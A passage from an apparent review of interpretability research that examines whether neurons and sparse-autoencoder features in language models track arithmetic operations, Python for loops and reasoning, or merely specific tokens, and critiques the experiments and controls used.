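$$E \approx (a^{\text{corrupt}} - a^{\text{clean}})\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

Here $a^{\text{clean}}$ is the neuron's activation on the original prompt, $a^{\text{corrupt}}$ is its activation on a prompt with a different answer, and $m$ is the quantity that $E$ measures. The second stage takes the 2,000 highest-ranked neurons in each layer, replaces their activations one at a time, and calculates $E$ exactly. The researchers kept the top 200 per layer.

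The first stage ranks neurons by the mean of their estimated effects plus one standard deviation. Naganna and colleagues say this favours strong and consistent effects, but adding the standard deviation raises the rank of neurons whose effects vary more. This probably doesn't matter much, because the shortlist is long and the final ranking uses only the mean.

They ranked neurons separately for each format and then compared the lists. The overlap, measured as the number of neurons on all three lists divided by the number on at least one, was greatest with about 50 to 100 neurons per layer and fell as the lists grew longer. Chance can't explain the overlap, because even three random lists of 200 neurons per layer would be expected to share less than one neuron across all 16 layers.

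Naganna and colleagues argue that general-purpose neurons would have produced a steadily rising overlap instead. This argument is less convincing, because neurons that strongly affect every prediction would be near the top of all three lists. GPT-2's last layer has such neurons, and they came up for both facts and grammar. Testing whether the shared neurons also matter for text without numbers would help, but the paper describes no such test.

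### Keeping, removing and copying the shared neurons

The researchers tested whether the shared neurons are sufficient by setting every other MLP neuron from layer 16 upwards to its average. They left attention and the earlier layers unchanged. They measured the correct answer's logit (the score from which the model calculates its probability) as a fraction of the highest logit, then rescaled it so that the intact model scores 1 and a model with all attention heads and MLP neurons set to their averages scores 0. For addition and subtraction, this "keep-only" score came close to 1 when the lists contained 100 to 500 neurons per layer. It rose more gradually for multiplication and division.

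The opposite experiment, "knockout", set only the shared neurons to their averages. The score fell rapidly, while averaging the same number of random neurons had little effect. In both experiments, the score measures how close the correct answer's logit is to the highest logit, which isn't the same as accuracy. If the correct answer has a logit of 18 and a wrong answer has 20, the score is 0.9 even though the model answers incorrectly.

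The third experiment used arithmetic problems that the model solved in one format but not in another. Llama-3-8B had many of these for multiplication, which it got right 96.9 per cent of the time in code, 75.4 per cent in symbols and 65.3 per cent in word problems. The researchers copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run to the failed one, at the final token only. With lists of about 50 neurons per layer, this corrected more than 97 per cent of failed additions and subtractions in symbols, whether the activations came from code or word problems. For multiplication, it corrected 80 to 85 per cent. For division, it corrected about 90 per cent with activations from word problems, but the results with code varied.

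In one of the study's two controls, copying the same number of randomly chosen neurons repaired almost no failures. This rules out the possibility that any change of that size would help. But random neurons are unlikely to carry the answer, so a better comparison would use neurons that rank equally high in one format and are absent from the other lists. If copying these repaired just as many failures, the overlap between lists would not explain the repairs.

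The second control copies activations from a sum with different numbers. The paper defines this mismatched condition but gives no figure for it in the discussion of the results. The repair rate should be low in any case, because the other sum would usually have a different answer. Suppose 25 + 7 fails in symbols. Copying from a correct run on 40 + 13 should push the model towards 53 whether the neurons represent the calculation or simply promote the answer. Copying from 14 + 18, which also equals 32, would be a more useful test. If it repaired as many failures as copying from 25 + 7, the neurons would be encoding the result and not the two numbers.

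Naganna and colleagues conclude that failures in one format occur mainly because the same neurons activate differently, not because the model uses different neurons. But copying late activations from a successful run can produce the correct answer without showing what went wrong. If attention had brought the wrong number to the final token, for example, the copied activations would still produce the correct answer, even though the fault was in attention.

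### Do the shared neurons follow the same rules?

The researchers also applied Nikankin and colleagues' rules to the shared neurons, separately in each format, and grouped the rules into families such as "operand range" and "result remainder". A neuron can belong to several families. The table shows how often a neuron in Llama-3-8B belonged to exactly the same families in all three formats, and how often it did when the researchers shuffled the labels among neurons.

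| Operation | Same families in all three formats | After shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 53.9% | 5.2% |
| Subtraction | 23.5% | 0.9% |
| Multiplication | 20.1% | 2.4% |
| Division | 24.8% | 2.1% |

Partial agreement was much higher. On average, 75 per cent of the families a neuron had in either of two formats were present in both. The 76 per cent overlap for multiplication looks less impressive because shuffled labels gave 57 per cent.

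Some of the agreement also comes from the method. Labels about results depend partly on the neuron's output vector, which is fixed and therefore the same for symbols, stories and code. A neuron that was active on every sum and promoted answers in the 200s could get the same label in every format, whatever it responded to. For addition, 75 to 81 per cent of the labels in each format concern the result. Shuffling doesn't correct for this, because it gives neurons labels based on other neurons' output vectors. A fairer baseline would calculate labels from each neuron's output vector alone.

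Labels about the operands are based only on activations, so they are better evidence about what a neuron responds to. They vary more between formats. The count for operand ranges was 167 in symbols and 175 in word problems but only 96 in code.

### What a change of format leaves the same

A word problem can describe addition without a plus sign, so the shared neurons can't all be detectors for that symbol. The Python version is a weaker test because Python also uses "+" for addition. The wording varies much more here than in the paraphrases used for fact neurons, so the overlap is good evidence that these neurons don't depend on one way of posing the problem.

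However, the two numbers and the answer stay the same. If a neuron promotes "52", the model can use it to finish a symbolic sum, a story or a line of code, and a ranking based on the probability of "52" would favour it in all three. Copying its activation would also help repair a failed sum. A neuron that promotes only one number probably wouldn't rank highly, because the selection prompts have many different answers. But a neuron that promotes all answers in the 200s, or all answers ending in 8, could pass every test in the study.

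Naganna and colleagues chose Llama-3 models because their vocabularies have a single token for every whole number from 0 to 999, so their experiments also leave out answers split across several tokens. They could easily have split the numbers in the question, for example "347" into "34" and "7", to test whether the neurons depend on the original number tokens. Splitting the answer is harder because the model chooses its own output tokens, but a researcher could end the prompt with "17 + 35 = 5" and see whether the neurons help the model continue with "2".

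An earlier paper, *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models* (Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan, 2023), did change the answer token. It gave GPT-J sums in numerals and in number words, so that the answer was "7" in one case and "seven" in the other. It then ranked the 4,096 coordinates of the MLP output in layer 19 by their effect on the answer and compared the top 400 for each format. The two sets had 50 per cent of their coordinates in common, against 9.8 per cent expected by chance.

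Another test used questions that require a number but no calculation, such as how many of one item Paul has when the prompt has just stated it. Only 22 to 23 per cent of the important coordinates overlapped with those for sums, although the answers were again numbers. So the coordinates that matter for sums aren't simply those that produce number tokens, and many of them still matter when the answer is a word. However, each coordinate combines the outputs of all the neurons in the MLP layer, so it doesn't correspond to a single neuron.

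In another experiment, Stolfo and colleagues copied activations between sums with the same answer, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. The late MLPs' share of the total effect fell from 40.2 per cent, for sums with different answers, to 4.4 per cent. Similar falls in three other models suggest that these MLPs mostly carry the result, not the numbers that lead to it. The size of the fall may be exaggerated. When $r$ and $r'$ are the same, the score reduces to

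$$E = \frac{(q-1)^2}{2q}, \qquad q = \frac{P^*(r)}{P(r)}$$

Squaring shrinks small effects much more than large ones, which could make the early layers, where the changed numbers enter, look more dominant than they are.

### Separating the operation from the result

The missing experiment is simple to design. It needs at least two operations and two answers, with each operation leading to each answer:

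| | Answer 52 | Answer 73 |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 17 + 35 | 28 + 45 |
| Subtraction | 91 − 39 | 96 − 23 |

A neuron for addition should be active across the top row, and a neuron for the result 52 should be active down the left column. A neuron active only in the top left cell depends on both the operation and the result, or on the particular numbers in the problem, so each cell needs many different problems. The activation-copying test could use the same design. If activations from 91 − 39 corrected a failed run of 17 + 35 as well as activations from a correct run of 17 + 35 in another format did, the shared neurons would not need to represent addition.

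Studies differ on how much the neurons for different arithmetic operations overlap. Nikankin and colleagues emphasise that the important neurons differ between operations, and report an average overlap of 54 per cent. They calculated this by dividing the number of neurons on both operations' lists by the number on either list. If the lists are the same length, about 70 per cent of the neurons on one are also on the other, which is consistent with neurons that promote results. Baeumel and colleagues selected neurons by their sensitivity to digits instead of their effect on the answer, and found an overlap between addition and subtraction of only 9 to 20 per cent among the top 100 neurons in each layer.

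Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) compared different operations with the same answer in *Beyond the Readout*, though not in single neurons. They studied Gemma4-12B-it, which accepts text and images, and looked for 22 directions in the residual stream that control its answer. When the addition and subtraction problems were both text or both images, directions found for addition were on average 77.3 per cent as effective for subtraction as directions found for subtraction itself, on a scale where random directions score zero. The model therefore represents the results of the two operations in largely the same way just before it answers.

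Because Gemma writes one digit at a time, the researchers could also separate the result from the next token. They split the 22 directions into 9 that determine the next digit and 13 that have no direct effect on it. When they changed only the 13 to match 57 instead of 52, the model still wrote "5" first, but the second digit changed as intended in 77.6 per cent of such tests. The model therefore already represents more of the number than the digit it is about to write. This fits with Gemma 2's smaller group of neurons for the digit after next, and it means a component that tracks the result need not be tied to the next token.

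Even these hidden directions aren't specific to calculation, since Juan and colleagues found the same arrangement of numbers when the model only had to repeat one. Similar tests on single neurons could use questions whose answer isn't a number, such as "Is 17 + 35 equal to 52?" A neuron that only promotes "52" should be inactive just before "Yes", while a neuron for the result or for addition might still be active. Comparing its activity on "Is 91 − 39 equal to 52?", which has the same result but uses subtraction, would then show whether it responds to the result or to addition.

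## The word "for" and the for loop in a Python model

Program code makes the same-word test easier to run, because the rules of a programming language settle what each word is doing. Ait Hou and Hwa's "bank" sentences depended on annotators who judged the sense of each word. In Python, a program called a parser makes that decision. The Python documentation's *Full Grammar specification* sets out the rules behind the parser, which leave no doubt about the role of "for" in lines like these:

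| Line of Python | Role of "for" |
|---|---|
| `for price in prices:` | starts a loop, which repeats instructions for each item |
| `[price * 2 for price in prices]` | part of a comprehension, which builds a list in one expression |
| `# wait for input` | a word in a comment, which Python ignores |
| `"open for business"` | a word in a string, which is text that the program treats as data |

Wilam (2026), in *CSP-Atlas*, asked whether a model processing a for loop responds to the loop or to the word "for". He studied a small model from OpenAI and looked for coordinates of the MLP output that were active on a construct but not when its keyword appeared only in a string, a comment or a name. For the group of 18 constructs that includes the for loop, 32 of the 55 most active coordinates in layer 5 (58 per cent) met this condition, which is only about two per construct. Wilam also read every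 coordinate at the last token of the prompt instead of at the keyword, so some may have passed because programs with a loop end differently from programs with "for" in a string.

### Three sets of prompts

In *Calibrated concept profiles*, Wilam reads individual neurons in OpenCoder-1.5B at the keyword itself. Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2024), who describe the model in *OpenCoder*, trained it on code in 607 programming languages. It has 24 layers of 6,144 gated neurons, or 147,456 in all.

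The study uses three sets of prompts. Set A contains for loops. Set B contains the word "for" in other roles, including comments, strings, variable names and comprehensions. Set C is ordinary code, chosen without regard to any construct, to show how each neuron usually behaves.

A program generates all the prompts. It combines eight loop shapes with 90 surroundings to make the 720 prompts in set A, and set B is the same size. Names, nesting and nearby statements appear about as often as in a collection of 253,398 public Python files. The program also tries to give A and B the same mix of nearby statements. Otherwise a neuron for "if" could look like a neuron for loops, because loops often have an "if" near them.

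Wilam built such sets for 188 constructs, from loops to built-in functions such as `len`. He kept the 169 for which at least 80 per cent of the prompts in both A and B had the same token at the read position. He checked this only for indented code.

### One number per neuron

The method first restates each activation $a$ in units of the neuron's ordinary spread, then subtracts the average for set B from the average for set A:

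$$z = \frac{a - \mu_0}{\sigma_0}, \qquad \pi = \text{mean of } z \text{ over A} - \text{mean of } z \text{ over B}$$

Here $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ are the neuron's mean and standard deviation on set C. Wilam calculates them separately for 20 kinds of position, defined by the type of token (such as a keyword or a symbol) and how far through the prompt it comes. The list of $\pi$ values for all the neurons is the construct's *profile*.

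Suppose a neuron has a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.5 on ordinary code. If it averages 2.0 on loops and 0.9 on other uses of "for", then

$$\pi = \frac{2.0 - 0.4}{0.5} - \frac{0.9 - 0.4}{0.5} = 3.2 - 1.0 = 2.2$$

so the neuron responds to a loop by 2.2 of its ordinary standard deviations more than to the word alone. A pure detector for "for" would have the same average on both sets and score about zero, however strongly it fired.

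The formula resembles Cohen's $d$, but it divides by the neuron's spread on ordinary code instead of its spread within the two groups. A neuron's score therefore doesn't rise just because its activation varies little on set A. In the invented Paris example, the word detector ranked first because of that low variation.

### Measuring the noise

Before comparing two constructs, we need to know how much a single construct's profile varies from one set of prompts to another. Wilam generated the prompts twice, with the same eight shapes but new names and surroundings, and calculated a profile from each set. The two profiles of a typical construct had a cosine similarity of 0.986.

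He then took the 5 per cent of neurons with the highest scores, 7,373 neurons, as the construct's *carriers*. The two draws for the for loop shared 87.2 per cent of their carriers. Because both draws represent the same construct, this is the practical ceiling for any comparison with the loop. Two random sets of this size would share 5 per cent.

Both draws use the same shapes, so comparing them doesn't measure noise from the choice of shapes. Wilam found that this made the noise estimate too small for many constructs, and he calculated margins of error by resampling the shapes instead. The problem is probably minor for the for loop, because most of what a loop's shape determines comes after the word "for", in text the model has not yet processed.

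As another check, Wilam randomly shuffled the A and B labels among the prompts for 31 constructs and recalculated the profiles, to see how large a profile the method produces by chance. In layer 12, the real profile was typically 10.7 times as large as the 95th percentile of the shuffled ones, and always at least 7.2 times as large.

This is good evidence that the model's neurons respond differently to a word used as a keyword than to the same word elsewhere. A model that had only token detectors at "for" would fail the check. But shuffling removes every difference between the two sets, not just the grammatical one, so the check doesn't show which difference the neurons respond to.

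### One token in two roles, one role with two tokens

The central comparison is between the keyword's two tokens, " for" in an indented loop and "for" in a loop at the left margin. The model's starting vectors for the two have a cosine similarity of 0.056, no closer than a random pair. This is a little surprising, because GPT-2 has neurons that respond to both " on" and "on", which suggested that such pairs start out alike.

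Wilam compared the loop's carriers with those of four kinds of comprehension, and the carriers of indented loops with those of unindented ones:

| Comparison | Share of carriers in common | Expected by chance | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop and comprehension | 0.250–0.266 | 0.05 | 0.872 |
| Indented and unindented loop | 0.494 | 0.05 | 0.837 (unindented), 0.850 (indented) |

Loops and comprehensions should share nearly as many carriers as the ceiling allows if the carriers depend only on the token, and so should indented and unindented loops if the carriers depend only on the role. Both overlaps are well above chance and well below the ceiling, so Wilam concludes that the carriers depend on neither the token alone nor the role alone. The same pattern holds for "if", whose carriers as a statement and as part of an expression overlap by 0.266.

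The first half of this conclusion follows partly from the method, because subtracting set B removes pure token detectors before the comparison starts. They could not have produced a high overlap even if the model had many of them. The table tests whether neurons that distinguish a loop from other uses of "for" also depend on which token begins the loop, and about half of them appear to.

The measured overlap between loops and comprehensions is probably a little too low. For the 18 constructs whose keyword has a second grammatical role, prompts with that role make up just under a fifth of set B on average, so a neuron that responded equally to loops and comprehensions would lose about a fifth of its score. A third of the loop prompts are also unindented and use the token "for", whereas a comprehension normally uses " for", with a leading space. Neither problem seems large enough to explain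 the whole gap between 0.25 and 0.87.

It is also unclear what the shared quarter has in common. A neuron for repetition would belong to both sets, but so would a general-purpose neuron. Wilam (2026), in *Representational drift in a code model*, reports that a typical pair of constructs shares 0.130 of its carriers, so about half of the overlap between loops and comprehensions may have nothing to do with "for" or with repetition. (Most of the constructs are built-in names, which makes the typical pair a rough baseline.)

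The 0.494 for the two loop tokens may be too low as well. In unindented code, the "for" inside a comment still usually follows a space, so set B mostly contains " for" while set A contains "for". Detectors for the unspaced token would then remain after the subtraction and appear among the carriers of unindented loops only. The comparison also changes both the token and the loop's position in the program. Retokenisation could separate these changes by giving the model an indented loop that begins with the unspaced "for".

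Roughly 3,600 neurons are carriers for both kinds of loop. These are the best candidates for loop neurons because, with either token, each responds more to a loop than to other uses of the word.

### What the model has read at "for"

When a left-to-right model processes "for", its input doesn't yet include the variable, the colon or the code to be repeated. It can recognise a loop only from the preceding text. The main evidence is that "for" is the first word on its line and no bracket or string is still open.

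A much simpler neuron could score highly because of this. GPT-2 has neurons that respond to the previous token. A similar neuron in OpenCoder that detected a new line or an indent would be active on loops and mostly inactive on comments, strings and ordinary comprehensions. It would pass the shuffled-label check and appear in the carriers for both tokens, but it would respond just as well to the start of an "if" statement.

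There is some evidence on how common such neurons are, but it is mixed. The loop's carriers are concentrated among neurons that also carry many other constructs, as we would expect of neurons that detect the start of a line. But when Wilam grouped constructs by the carriers they share, statements did not separate from expressions. Statements usually begin a line and expressions often don't, so statements should have grouped together if neurons for the start of a line dominated the carriers.

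A comprehension written over several lines would be a better test:

```python
totals = [
    price * 2
    for price in prices
]
```

Here " for" is the first word on an indented line, as in an indented loop, but the open bracket makes it part of a comprehension. A neuron that detects the start of a line would still be active, but one that detects loops would not.

### Removing the carriers, and a classifier that is always right

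Wilam tested whether the carriers affect the model's output by setting all of a construct's carriers to zero and measuring how well the model predicted tokens that the grammar determines, such as the colon that has to follow `for x in y`. Only 16 constructs have positions suitable for this test. Zeroing the carriers increased the prediction error by a median of 0.40 nats more than zeroing the same number of random neurons (95 per cent interval 0.10 to 0.70). An increase of 0.40 nats cuts the probability of the right token by about a third. The largest effect was 5.95 nats for "try", enough to lower a probability from 92 per cent to about 0.2 per cent.

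For 8 of the 16 constructs, removing the carriers did more damage than removing any of 320 random sets, so the carriers matter for these predictions, at least as a group. But predicting the colon also requires detecting that the word "for" has occurred, so removing neurons that detect only the word could have the same effect. Random neurons are again an easy baseline to beat. A more informative comparison would remove neurons that serve as many constructs as the carriers do, but not the one being tested.

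Wilam also trained a linear classifier, or *linear probe*, for each construct to tell set A from set B using the activations in one layer. The probes' median accuracy on the trained model was 99.9 per cent, and it was almost as high at separating loops from comprehensions.

Such accuracy can't establish whether the neurons respond to loops or to something else, because the probe can use any difference between the sets, including the new line before a loop. Even when a probe read the neurons of a copy of the model with random weights, which has learned nothing about Python, it was right 80.2 per cent of the time. The sets must therefore differ in superficial ways that a random network preserves. The overlap of carriers can show that one construct depends on its token more than another does, but the probe can't, because nearly every construct scores close to 100 per cent after training.

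### How much depends on the prompts, the cut-off and the model

For eight constructs, including the for loop, the program failed to match the nearby statements in sets A and B. The largest mismatch for each ranged from 19 to 68 percentage points, against a planned limit of 15. Wilam could correct for this in two cases, the for loop and "with", by giving some prompts more weight. The correction changed the loop's profile by about three times the difference between two draws, but its list of carriers stayed the same to within the noise. For "with", the list of carriers changed too.

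The profile also depends on the kind of code around the construct. Changing the mix of names and surrounding code typically changed the profile 2.3 times as much as drawing new prompts did. The generated code is often odd, with loops over names like `closing_brace_pos_store`, and Wilam has not compared it with human-written code.

The 5 per cent cut-off gives every construct exactly 7,373 carriers, regardless of how many neurons are related to it, so this number does not estimate how many loop neurons exist. A small change in scores can also move neurons near the cut-off into or out of the set.

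All the results on carriers come from one researcher and one small model. Wilam has released the prompts and the lists of carriers, so others could check the overlaps. He also tested whether the prompts suit Pythia-1.4B, but its tokeniser splits comprehensions differently, and the prompts failed the check that sets A and B share a token. Repeating the comparison between loops and comprehensions on that model would need a new design.

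*What, Where, and How* (2026), also by Wilam, applied the cruder method, which reads the end of the prompt, to two larger models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, with prompts in Python and Rust. The share of units that responded to a construct but not to its bare keyword was 5.1 times as high for Rust's "for" as for Python's. Wilam attributes this to Rust's stricter syntax making the word less ambiguous.

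That study also compared seven pairs of equivalent constructs in the two languages. One pair is the keyword that starts a function definition, `def` in Python and `fn` in Rust. Comparing these is closer to a synonym test than comparing two tokens for "for", because the words differ. According to the study's code repository, piotrwilam's *Atlas2x2*, the test for shared neurons succeeded for all seven pairs in DeepSeek's model and six in Qwen's.

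### The carriers keep changing

The paper on representational drift follows the same 169 constructs through OpenCoder's training, using 35 copies of the model saved between 4 billion and 2 trillion tokens. Prediction errors at positions determined by the grammar had mostly stopped falling by 84 billion tokens, 4 per cent of the way through. But for all 169 constructs, the set of carriers was still changing at the last copy by more than the noise between two draws.

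By the end of training, only 14 per cent of the neurons that had been carriers at 84 billion tokens were still in the set, compared with 5 per cent expected by chance. Wilam removed these old carriers from the final model and found a median effect 0.14 nats larger than that of removing random neurons, with an interval that includes zero. Other neurons had taken over their role. Some of the changes were temporary, since 57 per cent of the neurons that left a set later returned to it, while only 17 per cent of similar neurons that had not just left entered it.

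The overlap between the carriers of indented and unindented loops did show a clear trend, rising from 44 per cent of the ceiling at the first copy to 59 per cent at the last. It rose for all twelve constructs whose keyword has one token when indented and another when unindented. The model's response to a loop therefore came to depend less on which token begins it, although this trend was far from complete after two trillion tokens.

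A list of loop neurons therefore applies to one saved copy of a model, and even a correct label may become wrong after more training of this kind. Most of Yona and colleagues' entity cells remained after instruction tuning, but that stage usually changes a model much less than the original training.

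## Features said to detect reasoning, tested by inserting words

No parser can decide whether a text contains reasoning in the way that Python's parser can decide whether "for" begins a loop. Many researchers have looked for reasoning inside language models with sparse autoencoders instead of studying neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild a model's activations at each token by combining a few directions from a large learned set. Each direction is called a *feature*, and its activation is the amount of it in the reconstruction. Researchers can therefore study features in place of neurons, and they often select them with the same kind of contrast set.

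Choosing features by their activity at particular words risks mistaking word detectors for concept detectors, and some features do respond alike to two senses of one word. *I Have Covered All the Bases Here* scores features by their activity at words that reasoning models often use, such as "wait". A feature for changing one's mind would score well, but so would a detector for "wait". In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out that a request to wait by an entrance contains the word without any change of plan, and that someone who finds a route blocked can try another without using the word.

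### Choosing the candidates

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested features selected using a contrast set. The positive examples came from either s1K-1.1, a collection of worked solutions to 1,000 hard mathematics problems, or General Inquiry, a collection of written reasoning about science, puzzles and everyday decisions. The negative examples came from the Pile, a large collection of general English text.

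They used 1,000 texts of each kind, cut to 64 tokens, and took each feature's highest activation in each text. They ranked the features by Cohen's $d$ and kept the top 100 that also passed two other statistical tests. The average $d$ of the selected features ranged from 0.60 to 1.02, depending on the model, layer and collection.

This contrast set does not control for subject, tone or grammatical person, which differ between the two groups along with reasoning. Cutting a text to 64 tokens also normally keeps its opening, where phrases such as "First, I need to" are common and the reasoning may have barely begun.

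The features selected from the two collections were also mostly different. In the two Gemma 3 models, the top 100 lists shared between 11 and 32 features. A feature for reasoning in general should be on both lists, so this small overlap was already a reason to doubt the label for most of the candidates.

### The injection test

For each candidate feature, Ma and colleagues listed the tokens and the two- and three-token sequences on which it was most active. They then compared its activation on 500 ordinary passages with its activation on 500 ordinary passages into which they had inserted some of those tokens or sequences. All the passages were 64 tokens long.

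They tried eight ways of inserting them. Four used three single tokens, which they put at the start, scattered through the passage, substituted for existing tokens or wrote as a list with commas. Two used a pair of two-token sequences, and the other two used one three-token sequence. The largest of the eight values of $d$ decided the feature's class:

- *token-driven* if $d$ was at least 0.8
- *partially token-driven* from 0.5 to 0.8
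- *weakly token-driven* from 0.2 to 0.5
- *context-dependent* below 0.2, or if the difference was not statistically significant

The table gives the range for each model over the layers and collections tested.

| Model (layers) | Token-driven | Partially | Weakly | Context-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B-Instruct (17, 22, 27) | 36–65% | 8–20% | 15–26% | 6–19% |
| Gemma-3-4B-Instruct (17, 22, 27) | 37–59% | 13–26% | 18–22% | 6–22% |
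| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (19) | 25–46% | 12–14% | 19–20% | 23–41% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (16) | 26–37% | 17–18% | 24–28% | 17–33% |
| Gemma-2-9B (21) | 6–8% | 4–9% | 29–33% | 54–57% |
| Gemma-2-2B (13) | 1–2% | 7–18% | 35–36% | 44–57% |

Together, the first three classes contain between 43 and 94 per cent of the candidates, depending on the setting. (The paper's abstract gives 45 to 90 per cent.) Excluding the weak class lowers the range to between 8 and 76 per cent. In the Gemma 2 models, the total exceeds half in only one of the four settings even with the weak class, and it is at most 20 per cent without it. A $d$ of 0.3 after insertion is well below the typical candidate's response to real reasoning, so inserted words explain only part of what a "weakly token-driven" feature does.

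### What activation by inserted words means

Using the best result from eight insertion methods makes features more likely to be classified as token-driven, but chance contributes little to this bias. With 500 passages in each group, a feature unaffected by the insertions would reach a $d$ of 0.2 by chance less than once in 1,000 tests, so testing eight methods would misclassify fewer than 1 such feature in 100. The more important problem is that a feature is classified as token-driven even if only one method works. In layer 22 of Gemma-3-12B, with s1K-1.1, putting tokens at the start was the most effective method for 69.7 per cent of features. Separate results for each method would show how many features depend on that method alone.

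The classification also compares altered passages only with unaltered ones. Inserting three tokens that a feature does not favour would be a useful control, because some features might activate on any interruption to a passage.

The term "token-driven" can also mislead, because it means that certain tokens are enough to raise a feature's activation, whereas a token detector is active almost only on its tokens. To measure something closer to the second property, Ma and colleagues calculated the share of each feature's total activation that fell on its 30 most activating tokens. In the same layer of Gemma-3-12B, about 80 per cent of candidates fell into one of the three token-driven classes in the injection test, but only 30 per cent had more than half of their activation on these tokens.

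The paper also reports that inserting words raised activation to the level of real reasoning text. In that layer, the mean was 417 on ordinary passages, 550 after insertion and 558 on reasoning, so insertion closed 94 per cent of the gap. However, the medians were 26, 69 and 144, so insertion closed only 36 per cent of the gap between medians. A few very large activations probably explain why the means are nearly equal.

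The inserted words may also not be neutral. A list of tokens like "therefore" may lead the model to predict an argument, even though the list isn't one. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) found that "Okay" opens 83 per cent of the synthetic reasoning texts in one stage of Olmo-3-7B's training data. The openings that led to the best mathematics results also made the model's hidden states in the text that followed more similar to its hidden states on reasoning texts. A feature that tracked whether the model was in this reasoning-like state might respond to an inserted "Okay" without being just a word detector.

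In that experiment the model continued the text itself, while the passages in the injection test continue as ordinary prose, so the effect may be weaker in the injection test. The position of the activation could help distinguish the explanations, because a word detector should stop being active right after the inserted token, while a feature for an expectation of reasoning should stay active for some time. The injection score can't show this difference if, like the selection score, it uses only the highest activation in each passage.

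### Counterexamples written by another model

Inserting words can show that a feature responds to something other than reasoning, but not whether it would miss reasoning expressed in other words. Ma and colleagues tested for such misses only in features that the injection test had classed as context-dependent. Some of the token-driven candidates could therefore also respond to reasoning that doesn't include the words that activate them most.

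For up to 20 context-dependent features in each setting, Gemini 3 Pro guessed what the feature detected and wrote two kinds of counterexample. A *false positive* was a text without reasoning that activated the feature to more than half of the feature's maximum activation on reasoning texts. A *false negative* was a paraphrase of a strongly activating reasoning text that reduced the activation to less than 5 per cent of that maximum. Gemini wrote five candidates of each kind per round, for up to ten rounds, and stopped when it had three successes of each kind.

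None of the 313 features tested in the six models qualified as a reasoning feature. Gemini rated another explanation as high-confidence for almost nine in ten of them. Counterexamples were also easy to find. Of 153 features tallied, 31 per cent needed only one round, meaning that at least three of the first five attempts of each kind succeeded.

Feature 4010 in layer 22 of Gemma-3-4B was active on "First, I need to" in a problem about adding 7 marbles and 2 marbles, and equally active on the same words in a sentence about wiping a table. It was inactive on a paraphrase that worked through the same addition without those words. Another feature in that layer responded to words common in school exercises, such as "eggs", "birds" and "sharing", whether or not the text contained a problem to solve.

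Gemini described feature 4010 as a detector for the phrase "First, I need to", active on the word "I". A left-to-right model has read only "First, I" at that point, so "need to" can't be part of the trigger. The real trigger may be three tokens long, which the injection test should in principle have been able to find. A feature classed as "context-dependent" may therefore still respond to a simple word pattern.

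Some of the other counterexamples are less convincing. One supposedly non-reasoning text describes someone working out whether a car's tyres need air, finding the recommended pressure and deciding which tyre looks low. This is practical reasoning, so a reasoning feature should respond to it. Another counterexample paraphrases a passage about how to approach an ethical question as a statement about where ethical risks arise. The paraphrase keeps the topic but removes the deliberation, so a feature that stays inactive on it hasn't necessarily failed.

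The standard is also very strict. Human concept cells sometimes respond to closely associated people, and a cell that did so three times and missed three descriptions would fail under similar rules. No feature passed, so the results include no example of a pass. Applying the procedure to features for simpler concepts, such as a city, would show whether any feature can pass. The marble example is persuasive without such a control because only the wording changes and the calculation stays the same.

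### Why a sparse autoencoder might favour cue words

Ma and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason to expect these results. Suppose that reasoning appears in a model's activations as

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

where $v_1$ is one fixed direction for a cue such as "wait", and $g$ is random variation spread evenly over many other directions. The autoencoder describes $h$ with a list of feature activations $z$, which in this simplified version minimises

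$$\|h - Wz\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

The columns of $W$ are the available directions, which are orthogonal, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for using them. The solution shrinks the coefficient of $h$ along each direction towards zero by $\lambda/2$, and sets coefficients with magnitude below $\lambda/2$ to zero.

For example, let $a$ and $b$ both equal 1, let $\lambda$ be 0.5 and spread $g$ over 100 directions. The cue's amount falls from 1 to 0.75, which leaves 56 per cent of its squared size. The amounts in the other directions are typically about 0.1 in size, below the cut-off of 0.25, so almost all of them become zero. Together they were as large as the cue, but the reconstruction keeps only about 0.2 per cent of their combined squared size.

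This explains how an autoencoder could lose reasoning even if its dictionary contained every relevant direction. But the explanation holds only if reasoning has no stable direction of its own. If it had one, the penalty would preserve that direction just as well as it preserves the cue.

### Steering the model with a feature

Researchers often support proposed reasoning features by *steering*, which means adding a feature's direction to the activations while the model writes. *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) reports an accuracy gain of 7 percentage points from redirecting models that had begun to reason incorrectly. The method first selects features that make the keywords of a reasoning strategy more likely. A feature that only promoted "wait" could pass this step, and writing "wait" might itself lead the model to check its work, so the gain doesn't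 establish what the feature represents.

Ma and colleagues steered Gemma-3-12B with three of their candidate reasoning features and found no improvement. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, accuracy fell from 37.9 per cent to 13.6, 20.2 and 33.3 per cent. They describe these changes as minimal or negative, but the first two are large. Those two scores are also below the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options, which suggests that strong steering often stopped the model from giving a usable answer, so the experiment provides little evidence about reasoning either way.

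### Later work on context and longer passages

Lin, Sondhi and Qi (2026), in *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality*, propose a test that needs no inserted words or paraphrases. They measure how strongly a small change to each earlier token would affect a feature's activation, convert these influences into shares $p(t)$ that add up to 1, and calculate

$$H = -\sum_t p(t)\log_2 p(t)$$

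$H$ is 0 if one token has all the influence and 7 if 128 tokens have equal influence. In a randomly drawn pair of one context-dependent and one token-driven reasoning feature, the context-dependent feature had the higher $H$ 73 to 84 per cent of the time. This supports the idea that the injection test detects a real difference between features.

However, a feature can use more context without following meaning. Features that scored higher on context use responded less to injected tokens (a correlation of −0.46), but their scores correlated positively with false negatives under paraphrase (0.27). If that second measure counts failures, as its name suggests, rewording was somewhat more likely to stop these features from activating. We would expect this from detectors for long stock phrases.

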